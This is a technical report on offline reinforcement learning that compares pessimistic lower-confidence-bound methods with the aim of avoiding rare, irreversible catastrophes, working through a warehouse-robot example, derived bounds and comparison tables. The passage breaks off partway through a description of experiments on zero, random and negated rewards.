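# Pessimism about expected return and the avoidance of catastrophic outcomes in reinforcement learning

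## Two meanings of caution: a good average and no disasters

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Its best-known successes came in games such as Go, where a program can lose a million times without doing harm. Mistakes in hospitals, on roads and in factories can do serious harm, so for these settings researchers have developed offline RL, which learns from records of past decisions instead of from trial and error. Much of the theory of offline RL rests on pessimism, the principle of assuming that a course of action will earn little reward if the records contain little about it. Researchers in AI safety want a different kind of caution, which keeps the probability of an irreversible disaster very small. The two are easy to confuse because both lead a program to avoid some of the things it knows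 little about.

### A robot, a bench and a stairwell

Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from a shelf to a packing bench. It can go the long way around the racks or take a shorter path along the edge of an open stairwell. The standard model for this kind of task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by its states (here the robot's position and speed), its actions (steering and braking), a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. The chance that a wheel slips is included in these probabilities. The definition also includes a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

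A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or the probabilities of choosing among several. The return of one trip is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and it varies between trips because wheels slip and people step into the aisle. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all the trips the policy might produce. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest J. Suppose a trip by the long route returns 8 points, a safe trip along the edge returns 9, and a fall down the stairwell returns −100.

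An online learner would find out about the edge by driving along it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that such experiments can have serious consequences when patients or customers are part of the environment, and that accurate simulators of people are hard to build. Offline RL therefore trains the learner on a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, with no contact with the environment until training is over. The behaviour policy is whatever generated that dataset, such as human drivers with a remote control in the warehouse or physicians in a hospital. Offline RL is considered safe partly because a program that only reads logs cannot break anything, but this applies only to training, not to what the finished policy does on the warehouse floor.

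The result then depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. If the drivers always took the long route, the data cover that route well but don't cover the edge. Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all pairs of states and actions, of how often the policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write C* for the coefficient of the best policy. A C* of 1 means that the data look as if the best policy had generated them. Steier (2026) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

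### Why rarely seen actions look too good

To outperform the drivers, a policy has to do something they did not do, so offline learning consists largely of answering "what if" questions from a log. If the floor by the stairwell is newly polished and one edge trip in five ends in a fall, the expected return of the edge route is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 100, or −12.8. But the log holds only three edge trips. There is about a 51% chance that all three went well, in which case their average return is 9, and a naive learner, which takes averages at face value, will send the robot along the edge.

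When there are many options, a bad one is almost certain to look good by luck. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions, the first of which pays out 99% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The dataset contains 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. At least one of the 999 bad actions almost certainly paid out on its only try, so it has a perfect record, while the good action's record is just short of perfect. The naive learner therefore picks a bad action. Estimates err in both directions, but choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

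The naive rule can fail even with plenty of data about the best action, because the other actions may have few samples. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there are problems in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data and the naive rule still loses a substantial, fixed amount of expected reward.

In tasks with many steps, the errors also compound. The usual methods estimate a Q-value for each state and action, meaning the expected return after taking that action in that state, and they build each estimate from the highest Q-value at the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the failure to this maximum, which may select an action that is absent from the dataset and still has its random initial Q-value. According to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, the inflated value then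 raises the estimate for the previous step, and the policy learns to favour the bad action even more. An online learner would discover the error by trying the action, but an offline learner can't collect the data to correct it.

A learner trained on perfect examples can still make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that copies correct actions from a fixed dataset and errs at a small rate ε in the states it trained on. Over a run of H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can collect new examples in the states it visits, the number grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 mistakes with the fixed dataset and 0.1 with the new examples.

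Researchers introduced pessimism to correct overestimation. Buckman and colleagues define it as choosing the policy that does best "in the worst possible world", meaning the least favourable environment that the data still allow. The common method subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows as data become scarcer, which gives a lower confidence bound (LCB). The edge route gets a heavy penalty because the data include only three trips along it, while the long route, with thousands of trips, gets almost none, so the robot stays away from the polished floor.

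Theorists claim that pessimism gives a better return from less data. Jiang and Xie show that a guarantee for the naive method requires data covering every policy the learner might consider, whereas a pessimistic method needs data covering only one good policy to do about as well as that policy. The measure in such results is suboptimality, the expected return of the best policy (or of some comparison policy) minus that of the learned one. Disasters such as falls affect this measure only through their effect on the average return.

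### Outcomes that cannot be repaired

The safety literature starts from a kind of event, the catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for any irreparable harm, whatever its scale, from accidents with autonomous weapons to a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. In an MDP, a catastrophe is entry into a failure state that the agent never leaves. The bottom of the stairwell is such a state if the fall wrecks the robot, and the harm is worse if the robot hits someone on the way down.

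*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reviews two other definitions of catastrophe: a return below some threshold, and a state from which the agent cannot get back to where it began. Taken literally, the first would include a very late delivery and the second a harmless one-way door. A catastrophe has to be both a failure and permanent. The decisive mistake may also come before the failure, as when a robot has two wheels over an edge but has not yet fallen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers this case by calling a state irrecoverable, at a chosen level p, if even the best policy from there would end up in an unsafe state with probability p or more.

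Most learning theory assumes that nothing the agent does is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual forms of this assumption: either something resets the agent at regular intervals, or every state can be reached from every other. The warehouse example has so far relied on it too, because a fall subtracts 100 points but the next trip still begins at the shelf.

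Safety researchers and offline RL researchers use the word "pessimism" differently. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) use it to mean that an agent with insufficient evidence should "prefer inaction to risky action". They reason that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. In offline RL, pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest cautious estimate of expected return, and the unqualified word is best kept for that meaning.

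### What a bound on the average leaves open

The warehouse robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment itself and remains even when the environment is fully known. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate both with a car. If the engineers know only that its mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty is epistemic, and a better scale would reduce it. If the same push on the accelerator produces a slightly different speed each time, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Both can apply to the same event. The robot's owner may not know how often wheels slip by the stairwell, which is epistemic uncertainty, and even an owner who knew the rate could not predict whether they will slip on the next trip, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

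The LCB penalty in pessimistic offline RL reflects uncertainty from limited data, so it shrinks as data accumulate. In a dry-floor version of the warehouse example, one edge trip in 1,000 ends in a fall, and the pooled logs of many warehouses contain 100,000 edge trips with about 100 falls. The expected return of the edge route is 0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 100, or about 8.9. With this much data, the pessimistic estimate is close to that value and well above the long route's 8 points, so a pessimistic learner chooses the edge. That choice is correct by the standard of expected return, but a warehouse that plans 1,000 such trips has a 63% chance of at least one fall.

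A lower bound on the mean return does not directly limit the spread of outcomes, but it can limit how often large losses occur. If no trip can return more than 9 and every fall returns −100, an average of at least 8 means that at most one trip in 109 ends in a fall. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a fall down the stairs would do.

A high-confidence guarantee of good average performance does not rule out disasters either. Steier motivates the theory with clinical trials and autonomous vehicles, where average performance is not good enough. The theory guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's average performance is within ε of the best policy's. That probability covers the randomness in learning, including which data the learner happened to get. The guarantee therefore makes a good average very likely, but does not ensure that very nearly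 every trip goes well.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) observe in *One Risk to Rule Them All* that the vast majority of offline RL research optimizes expected value and so disregards variation between runs. Similarly, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy with a high aggregate return may harm certain individuals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already pointed to objectives other than expected total reward as a better way to prevent rare, catastrophic events.

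Badings and colleagues write the two kinds of objective side by side, and the notation makes the difference plain. With G for the return and M for an environment drawn from a set of possible ones, the first is

max over π of min over M of E[G],

and the second is

max over π of min over M of P[reach the target without entering a bad state].

Both criteria select the policy that does best in the worst environment, so both are cautious in the same way about uncertainty in the environment. They differ in what they measure once the environment is fixed. The first measures the average return over trips, and the second measures the probability that a trip avoids the stairwell and reaches the bench. Many safety designs cap the probability of catastrophe instead of minimizing it, but they use the same type of measure as the second criterion.

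| | Pessimism about expected return | Avoidance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What is maximized or bounded | A cautious estimate of expected return, maximized | The probability of ever entering a failure state, minimized or held under a limit |
| Over what the worst case is taken | The environments that the data or the model allow; chance within each one averages out | In robust versions, the same environments; within each one, every run that ends in failure counts |
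| What counts as success | Small suboptimality | A total chance of catastrophe below the tolerated level |
| What a single failure costs | One low return among many, which good runs can offset | Everything that would have followed, with no way to make up for it |

A recent dispute within offline RL shows why the last row matters in practice. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner sometimes performs better on average without pessimism. In its simplest experiment there are two options, one that gives a reward half the time and one that the dataset never shows. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always stays with the familiar option. The paper's agent briefly tries the unseen option after deployment and then settles on whichever is better. Trying it lowers the average return slightly if it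 is worse and raises it a lot if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets the method was competitive with the leading pessimistic ones. Judged by expected return, this is a sound case for dropping pessimism on poor datasets. But if the unseen option takes a robot over the edge of a stairwell, a single try may destroy it.

Pessimism about return kept the robot away from the stairwell on the polished floor, where the log contained three edge trips, but sent it along the edge on the dry floor, where the log contained 100,000. When does pursuing a good average also prevent disasters?

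## What a lower confidence bound on return guarantees

A high estimated average return rules out frequent disasters only if the estimate is accurate, and a disaster too rare to appear in the logged data distorts it. The best-understood safeguard against such errors is the lower confidence bound (LCB). Theorists have proved guarantees on its performance, and a little algebra turns these into a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

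### The rule for a single decision

Rashidinejad and colleagues start with the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one decision and no later consequences. Each action pays a random reward between 0 and 1. The dataset holds N records, each with an action and the reward it earned, and N(a) is the number of records for action a. The learner gives every action a score,

score(a) = r̂(a) − b(a), with b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

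and picks the action with the highest one. Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward, |A| is the number of actions, log is the natural logarithm and δ is a small probability of error that the user accepts. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

The penalty b(a) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded rewards is likely to be from its true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true mean r(a) is simultaneously within b(a) of its recorded average. Quadrupling the number of records halves the penalty.

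The penalty grows in proportion to the width of the reward range. The warehouse robot's returns run from −100 to 9, a width of 109 points. With δ = 0.05 and two routes, three recorded trips along the stairwell give a penalty of about 93 points, so the stairwell route scores −84 even though it returned 9 each time. Ten thousand trips by the long route give a penalty of 1.6 points and a score of 6.4.

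### Where the guarantee comes from

Let a* be the action with the highest true mean and â the action that the learner picks. For any estimates r̂, the loss from picking â splits into three parts:

r(a*) − r(â) = [r̂(â) − r(â)] + [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)].

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a version of this identity for problems with many steps. It calls the overestimate of the chosen action, in the first bracket, the "spurious correlation", which is another name for the optimizer's curse. It calls the underestimate of the best action the "intrinsic uncertainty", and the last bracket the "optimization error", which is never positive if the learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

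When the LCB score replaces r̂ and the confidence intervals contain the true means, the chosen action's score is no higher than its true mean, so the spurious correlation can't be positive. This leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most 2b(a*). Jiang and Xie conclude more generally that the guarantee depends only on how far the method underestimates the best action.

The number of records of the best action in the dataset depends on C*. In a bandit, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data, so a share of one half gives C* = 2. In a discounted MDP, the best policy's later visits to a state and action count for less in the ratio that defines C*.

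If N is at least 8C*·log(1/δ), the dataset very probably contains at least N/(2C*) records of the best action. Putting that number into the penalty gives the result of Rashidinejad and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2·√( C*·log(2|A|/δ) / N ).

With two actions, C* = 2 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1 with a thousand records, and at most 0.019 with a hundred thousand. The same proof works for any other action in place of a*, with that action's corresponding figure replacing C*, so the data need to cover only one good action.

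No other method can do much better in general. To prove this for C* ≥ 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues build two bandits that differ only in their second action, which appears in a fraction 1/C* of the data. That action is slightly better than the first in one bandit and slightly worse in the other. If the difference is smaller than about √(C*/N), the data are too noisy to tell the bandits apart reliably, so any rule will choose wrongly in one of them with substantial probability.

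### Problems with many steps

Value iteration, the classic method for solving an MDP, repeatedly sets the value of a state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. VI-LCB, the version of Rashidinejad and colleagues, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the log and subtracts a penalty at each update:

Q(s,a) ← r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ·(estimated average of V at the next state),

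V(s) ← the highest Q(s,a) over the actions a.

Each state's estimated value depends on the estimated value of the next state, so the penalties add up along a path. A path through five states that the data covers poorly is penalized for all five.

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), covers tasks with a fixed number of steps H and works backward from the last step. Its penalty Γ can be any function that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error at every step, state and action. The resulting policy's expected return then falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This guarantee requires no assumption about coverage. If the log misses the best policy's path, the guarantee still holds but is weak, because the penalties there stay large.

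PEVI can also handle problems with too many states to count. In a linear MDP, a list of d features φ(s,a) describes each state and action, and expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The penalty becomes

Γ(s,a) = β·√( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ),

where β is a scaling constant and the matrix Λ adds up φφᵀ over the records, plus a small constant term. The expression plays the part of 1/√N(a) in the bandit. It is large for combinations of features that the log seldom contains, even if no single state appears twice. Jin and colleagues prove that the result is the best possible up to factors of d and H.

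Later work closed the remaining gap for MDPs with a finite number of states, S. The original VI-LCB uses a Hoeffding penalty, which depends on the largest possible return but not on how much returns vary. A penalty based on Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance into account. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty comes within ε of the best expected return using about SC*/((1−γ)³ε²) records, and that no method can do so with substantially fewer. When γ = 0.99, the number of records shown to be sufficient is about 10,000 times smaller than in the original analysis.

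| Setting | Guaranteed suboptimality | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One decision that depends on the state | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| MDP, Hoeffding penalty | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |
| MDP, Bernstein penalty | √(SC*/((1−γ)³N)) | √(SC*/((1−γ)³N)) |

*All entries leave out constants and logarithmic factors.*

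For tasks of H steps, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also proves matching upper and lower bounds. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a dataset of order H⁶SC* or larger, whereas the new one holds at every level of accuracy.

These are strong results about averages, but parts of the proofs show how little rare states can affect an average. When a single decision depends on the state, Rashidinejad and colleagues set aside all states that occur with probability below roughly C*/N. The log may never show the right action in such a state, but together these states can lower the average reward only by about C*S/N. An engineer worried about disasters might care most about these states. Chen and colleagues point out that learning a near-optimal policy can require fewer records than learning an accurate model of the transitions. A learner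 can therefore earn close to the best average return with very little information about where rare transitions lead.

### What the theory assumes about the log

The case for pessimism depends on who chose the actions in the log. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) fix the number of records for each action in advance and compare rules by their worst-case loss over all possible rewards. By that standard, LCB has no advantage over the naive rule or an optimistic rule that adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Up to logarithmic factors, all three have a worst-case loss of order 1/√n, where n is the smallest number of records for any action.

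This does not contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose worst case is taken only over problems with a given C*, where the data cover the best action reasonably well. Xiao and colleagues agree that LCB does well if the log contains many records of at least one good action. If it contains many records of bad actions and few of good ones, LCB picks a bad action and the optimistic rule picks a good one. They also find that when the actions with many records are a random selection from a long list, LCB has the better guarantee on most problems. Chen and colleagues say that the method "trusts" the preferences that the dataset reveals. That is reasonable when competent drivers made the log, but the log could also contain many records of a risky shortcut that drivers liked and had not yet had an accident on.

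### Sharper results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the theory to larger problems and other objectives. Jiang and Xie describe a method for state spaces so large that the learner has to approximate its values with a restricted class of functions. For each policy, the method keeps every value function in the class that fits the data well enough, and scores the policy by the lowest return that any of them predicts. Its suboptimality is of order

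(V_max/(1−γ))·√( C·log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of records, C measures coverage of the comparison policy, |F| and |Π| count the candidate value functions and policies, and V_max is the largest value the functions can take. The size of the possible returns again multiplies the whole bound, which turns out to matter for catastrophes.

Pessimistic learning can be faster when the objective also penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reviews upper and lower bounds of order 1/n, instead of 1/√n, for this setting. The faster rate applies to the combined objective, not to expected reward alone.

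Two more papers consider objectives other than average return. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies a family of objectives that can give bad runs extra weight. Its lower bound still grows with √(C*/K), where K is the number of recorded runs, so risk-sensitive objectives also require coverage. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) explains why such objectives need their own proofs. The sharpest standard analyses rely on the expected value of a sum being the sum of the expected values, and most risk measures lack this property.

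### From average reward to the probability of catastrophe

The bandit bound implies a limit on catastrophes, although none of these theorems is stated in terms of them. The derivation and arithmetic that follow are original to this report.

Suppose that a catastrophe gives a reward of −M and that every other reward lies between 0 and 1. The best action is safe and has mean reward r*. Rewards now span a range of width M + 1, so the guarantee on the average becomes

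r* − r(â) ≤ (M+1)·2·√( C*·log(2|A|/δ) / N ).

Let p be the probability that the chosen action causes a catastrophe each time the agent takes it. Since the other outcomes pay at most 1, its mean reward is at most (1−p) − pM, which equals 1 − p(M+1). Combining the two inequalities and dividing by M + 1 gives

p ≤ 2·√( C*·log(2|A|/δ) / N ) + (1−r*)/(M+1).

The second term would remain even with perfect estimates, as would the limit of one fall in 109 trips in the warehouse. Raising M shrinks this term, to 0.0005 when M = 1,000 and r* = 0.5.

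The first term does not contain M. A larger M makes every catastrophe count for more in the average, but it widens the range of possible rewards by the same factor, and the error in the estimated average grows with that range, so the two effects cancel. Raising the penalty M from a thousand to a billion therefore leaves this term unchanged, though there may be other reasons to choose one penalty over another.

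With C* = 2, two actions and δ = 0.05, reducing the first term to one in a thousand takes about 35 million records. Reducing it to one in a million takes about 35 trillion, because the term falls only with the square root of N. About 3,000 trials of a single action without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. Much of the gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance that the range permits. A rare catastrophe produces much less variance, and an action that never causes one produces almost none on this scale.

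### What a Bernstein penalty improves

A penalty that takes account of variance can use this difference. For an action with n records and sample variance V, a standard form of Bernstein's inequality gives the penalty

√( 2V·L/n ) + 7(M+1)·L/(3(n−1)), with L = log(4|A|/δ).

The guarantee depends only on the penalty for the best action. Since that action is safe, its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and V is at most about 1/4, however large M is. The same steps as before then lead to

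p ≤ (1−r*)/(M+1) + 2·√( 2V·L/n )/(M+1) + 14L/(3(n−1)),

where n now counts the records of the best action. For large M the square-root term almost disappears, and the last term, of order 1/n, decides how much data the learner needs. With the same settings it reaches one in a thousand at about 23,700 records of the safe action. Allowing for chance in how many such records the dataset contains, about 95,000 records in total are enough, some 370 times fewer than with Hoeffding's inequality. For one in a million the total is about 95 million instead of 35 trillion.

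If a learner sees only outcomes, no choice of penalty lets it rule out catastrophe probabilities smaller than the order of 1/n, where n is the number of recorded uses of an action. An action that causes a catastrophe on average once in n uses has about a 37% chance of showing none in n records, and its log then looks exactly like that of a harmless action. To rule out smaller probabilities, the learner needs other information, such as near misses, a physical model of the environment or a person who knows the environment.

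The same algebra used for bandits also limits the probability of catastrophe per run in an MDP, provided that every run with a catastrophe has a return of −M or less. Discounting can break this condition, because a catastrophe at step t lowers the return by only γᵗM. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 lowers the return by less than 1% as much as one at the start.

### A safe action and a risky one

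The bounds above are worst-case limits, and a learner may do much better in practice. An invented example shows how LCB behaves when a disaster is possible but rare. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001, so its mean is −0.001 and the safe action is better on average. The log contains 500 records of each action, and δ is again 0.05.

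The chance that 500 uses of the risky action include no disaster is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In a dataset with no disasters, the risky action's return averages 1 and the safe action's averages 0.5.

A learner that sees only rewards of 0.5 and 1 might assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is then 0.07 for both actions, and LCB picks the risky action, which scores 0.93 against 0.43 for the safe one. If the learner instead knows that a loss of 1,000 is possible, the penalty rises to 66.3 for both actions. LCB still picks the risky action, which scores −65.3 against −65.8 for the safe one. Xiao and colleagues note that LCB makes the same choice as the naive rule whenever all actions have the same number of records.

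The theorem holds in all of these datasets. It bounds the loss in average reward at 187 points, and the actual loss is about half a point. It bounds the probability of catastrophe at 19% per use, and the true probability is 0.1%. In the other 39% of datasets, at least one catastrophe appears, which lowers the risky action's average to −1 or below, so LCB picks the safe action.

More records of both actions help because the log is more likely to include disasters. With 5,000 records of each, the chance that LCB picks the risky action drops from 61% to about 12%. The chance is not zero because the risky action's average is still above 0.5 when the log has one or two disasters in 5,000 uses.

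Unequal numbers of records have a larger effect.

| Records of safe action | Records of risky action | Disasters in the log | Assumed reward range | Score of safe action | Score of risky action | LCB picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.93 | risky |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | −1,000 to 1 | −65.8 | −65.3 | risky |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.93 | risky |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | −1,000 to 1 | −20.5 | −65.3 | safe |
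| 500 | 5,000 | 5 | −1,000 to 1 | −65.8 | −21.0 | risky |

Given 5,000 records of the safe action, 500 of the risky one and the true reward range, LCB correctly chooses the safe action even though no disaster appears in the log. It avoids the risky action because 500 good outcomes are too few to rule out a large loss. If it instead assumes a reward range of 0 to 1, it picks the risky action again.

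The last row of the table swaps the record counts. The risky action now has 5,000 records, including five disasters, which is the expected number. The safe action has 500 records and no disasters. LCB picks the risky action, and would keep picking it until the log held 229 disasters, a rate of more than one in 22. With a Bernstein penalty, LCB still picks the risky action, which scores −3.8 against −23.3 for the safe one.

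Rashidinejad and colleagues explain that as the weight on the penalty grows, LCB comes to pick whichever action appears most often in the data. Using the true range has the same effect as increasing that weight. In this example, the average rewards differ by about half a point and the penalties differ by 45 points, so the number of records determines which action LCB picks. LCB favours actions with many records, and whether those actions can end in disaster affects its choice much less.

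## When avoiding unfamiliar actions also avoids disasters

A real robot is almost never in exactly the same position at the same speed twice, so a learner can seldom count how often the log contains an action in a given situation. Practical methods instead estimate how unfamiliar the action is. Three methods from 2020, MOReL, MOPO and CQL, illustrate the main approaches, and all of them give unfamiliar actions lower values than ordinary estimates would. This can prevent disasters if the log contains only safe behaviour and the learner stays close to it.

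### How three methods penalize the unfamiliar

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains a model of the environment on the log and lets the learner practise in the simulation. The model can be badly wrong about places the log doesn't cover, and a learner will exploit such errors. In the experiments, the real performance of a learner with no protection against this could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of training. MOReL therefore divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. From an unknown pair, the simulation always moves to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where the reward is −κ at every step. Known pairs keep their ordinary rewards.

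In the theory, κ is the size of the largest possible reward, so HALT is as bad as the worst future the robot could have. An empty aisle that the drivers never used gets the same penalty as a flight of stairs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, in which the extra state gives a reward of 0. This deters a learner only if it could get more than 0 by carrying on.

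A state-action pair counts as known if the model's probabilities for the next state are provably within α of the true ones, measured by the largest error in the probability of any event. With α = 0.01, a pair can count as known even if the model leaves out a one-in-1,000 fall. The practical version trains four neural networks on the same log and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions for the next state differ by more than a set amount. If falls are rare in the log, all four networks may predict no fall and agree closely enough for the pair to count as known.

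Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the hard boundary with a gradual penalty. The learner practises in a simulation with the reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u in methods of this type as disagreement among several models, which reflects only a lack of data. The original MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts, and Yu and colleagues intend this to capture chance in the environment too. But a standard deviation measures how widely the next state varies, not how bad it could be. A one-in-1,000 chance of a 3-metre fall gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 centimetres, and a harmless skid on an open floor could easily give more.

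MOPO also deliberately takes actions its data doesn't cover when the expected gain is worth the risk. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as it ran. The best run in the data scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable estimates of uncertainty, such a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that a well-tuned MOPO should in theory make only "safe" improvements on the behaviour policy, but in practice it often fails to match an expert whose data it was trained on. In this literature, a safe improvement usually means one that does not lower the expected return.

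Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no simulation. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective that lowers the Q-values of actions the learner currently favours and raises those of actions in the log. Levine and colleagues explain that the usual fitting error anchors the values of logged actions, so the new term mostly pushes down the others. If every state and action has its own separate value, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the update

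Q(s,a) ← target(s,a) − α·( μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 ).

Here the target is the ordinary estimate, μ(a|s) is the probability that the learner would choose action a in state s, β(a|s) is that action's share of the log in that state, and α is now the weight of the new term. Suppose the learner would take the stairwell route on half of all trips. The route's value drops by 9α if the drivers took it on 5% of trips, and doesn't change if they took it on half. The penalty doesn't depend on what lies beside the route. The resulting lower bound also holds only in states that appear in the log, and Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may meet other states once it is in use.

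### Unfamiliar actions and harmful ones

Researchers often present pessimism as a safety measure. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which pessimism keeps away from risky manoeuvres that are not sufficiently tested in the training data. This helps only when a manoeuvre is both risky and rare in the data. If the human drivers in the data often overtake on blind bends, the manoeuvre is familiar, and pessimism gives the car little reason to avoid it.

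Pessimism can also make an agent avoid an action that would prevent a disaster. Steier points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value might be high. In the warehouse, the drivers may never have needed to press the emergency stop. MOReL would then treat pressing it as a step into HALT, and a robot sliding towards the stairwell might do something more familiar instead.

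### Staying within the data

Li, Misra and colleagues report in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that offline learners often perform well, and avoid falling over, even when their training rewards are wrong. They attribute this to a hidden constraint in the algorithms combined with a bias in the data.

The constraint takes the form of a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with a limit on a second running total, the cost. Suppose that a step costs 1 if the data distribution never includes that state and action, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

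maximize the expected return under the recorded rewards, subject to an expected cost of 0.

A pessimistic method looks for the best policy that stays within the logged data. The proof relies on the log containing no information about rewards outside it. The method has to do reasonably well under every reward function that agrees with the log, including one that subtracts a huge amount for each step outside the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a "survival instinct". Their proof covers MOReL, MOPO and VI-LCB, among other methods, but not CQL.

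This differs from copying the log one action at a time. In an example on a grid with a key and a pool of lava, logged runs that touched the lava ended early, while the others continued to the time limit or to the key, where the agent could stay. A learner that copies common actions ends up in the lava, because the data include the steps leading there. PEVI, the pessimistic algorithm that works backward from the last step, reaches the key even with wrong rewards. It gives the lowest possible value to whatever would have followed a record that stops early, so it prefers actions that lead to long records.

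How well a learner performs by staying within the data depends on the data, so the second part of the explanation is what Li and colleagues call positive data bias. A dataset has a bias of 1/ε if every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem, using any of the wrong rewards considered, earns a true return within about ε of the best. If an optimal policy generated all the data, the bias is infinite, since acting optimally is the only way to stay within the data. Poor policies can also produce positive bias if their longer runs are also their better ones, as in the lava example.

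If the data distribution covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within it, the constraint ensures with high probability that the learned policy visits only safe states, even if the rewards are wrong. The policies that collected the data need not have been safe, because engineers can delete the unsafe states afterwards. However, it is easy to overlook that a safe policy must be able to stay within the remaining data. If engineers delete a robot's fall from the log but keep the moment just before it, when two wheels are already over the edge, no policy can stay within the data from that state.

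### Zero, random and negated rewards

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five methods. They replaced the true rewards in each dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Two of the methods, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others are CQL, IQL, and the Decision Transformer, which has no explicit pessimism.

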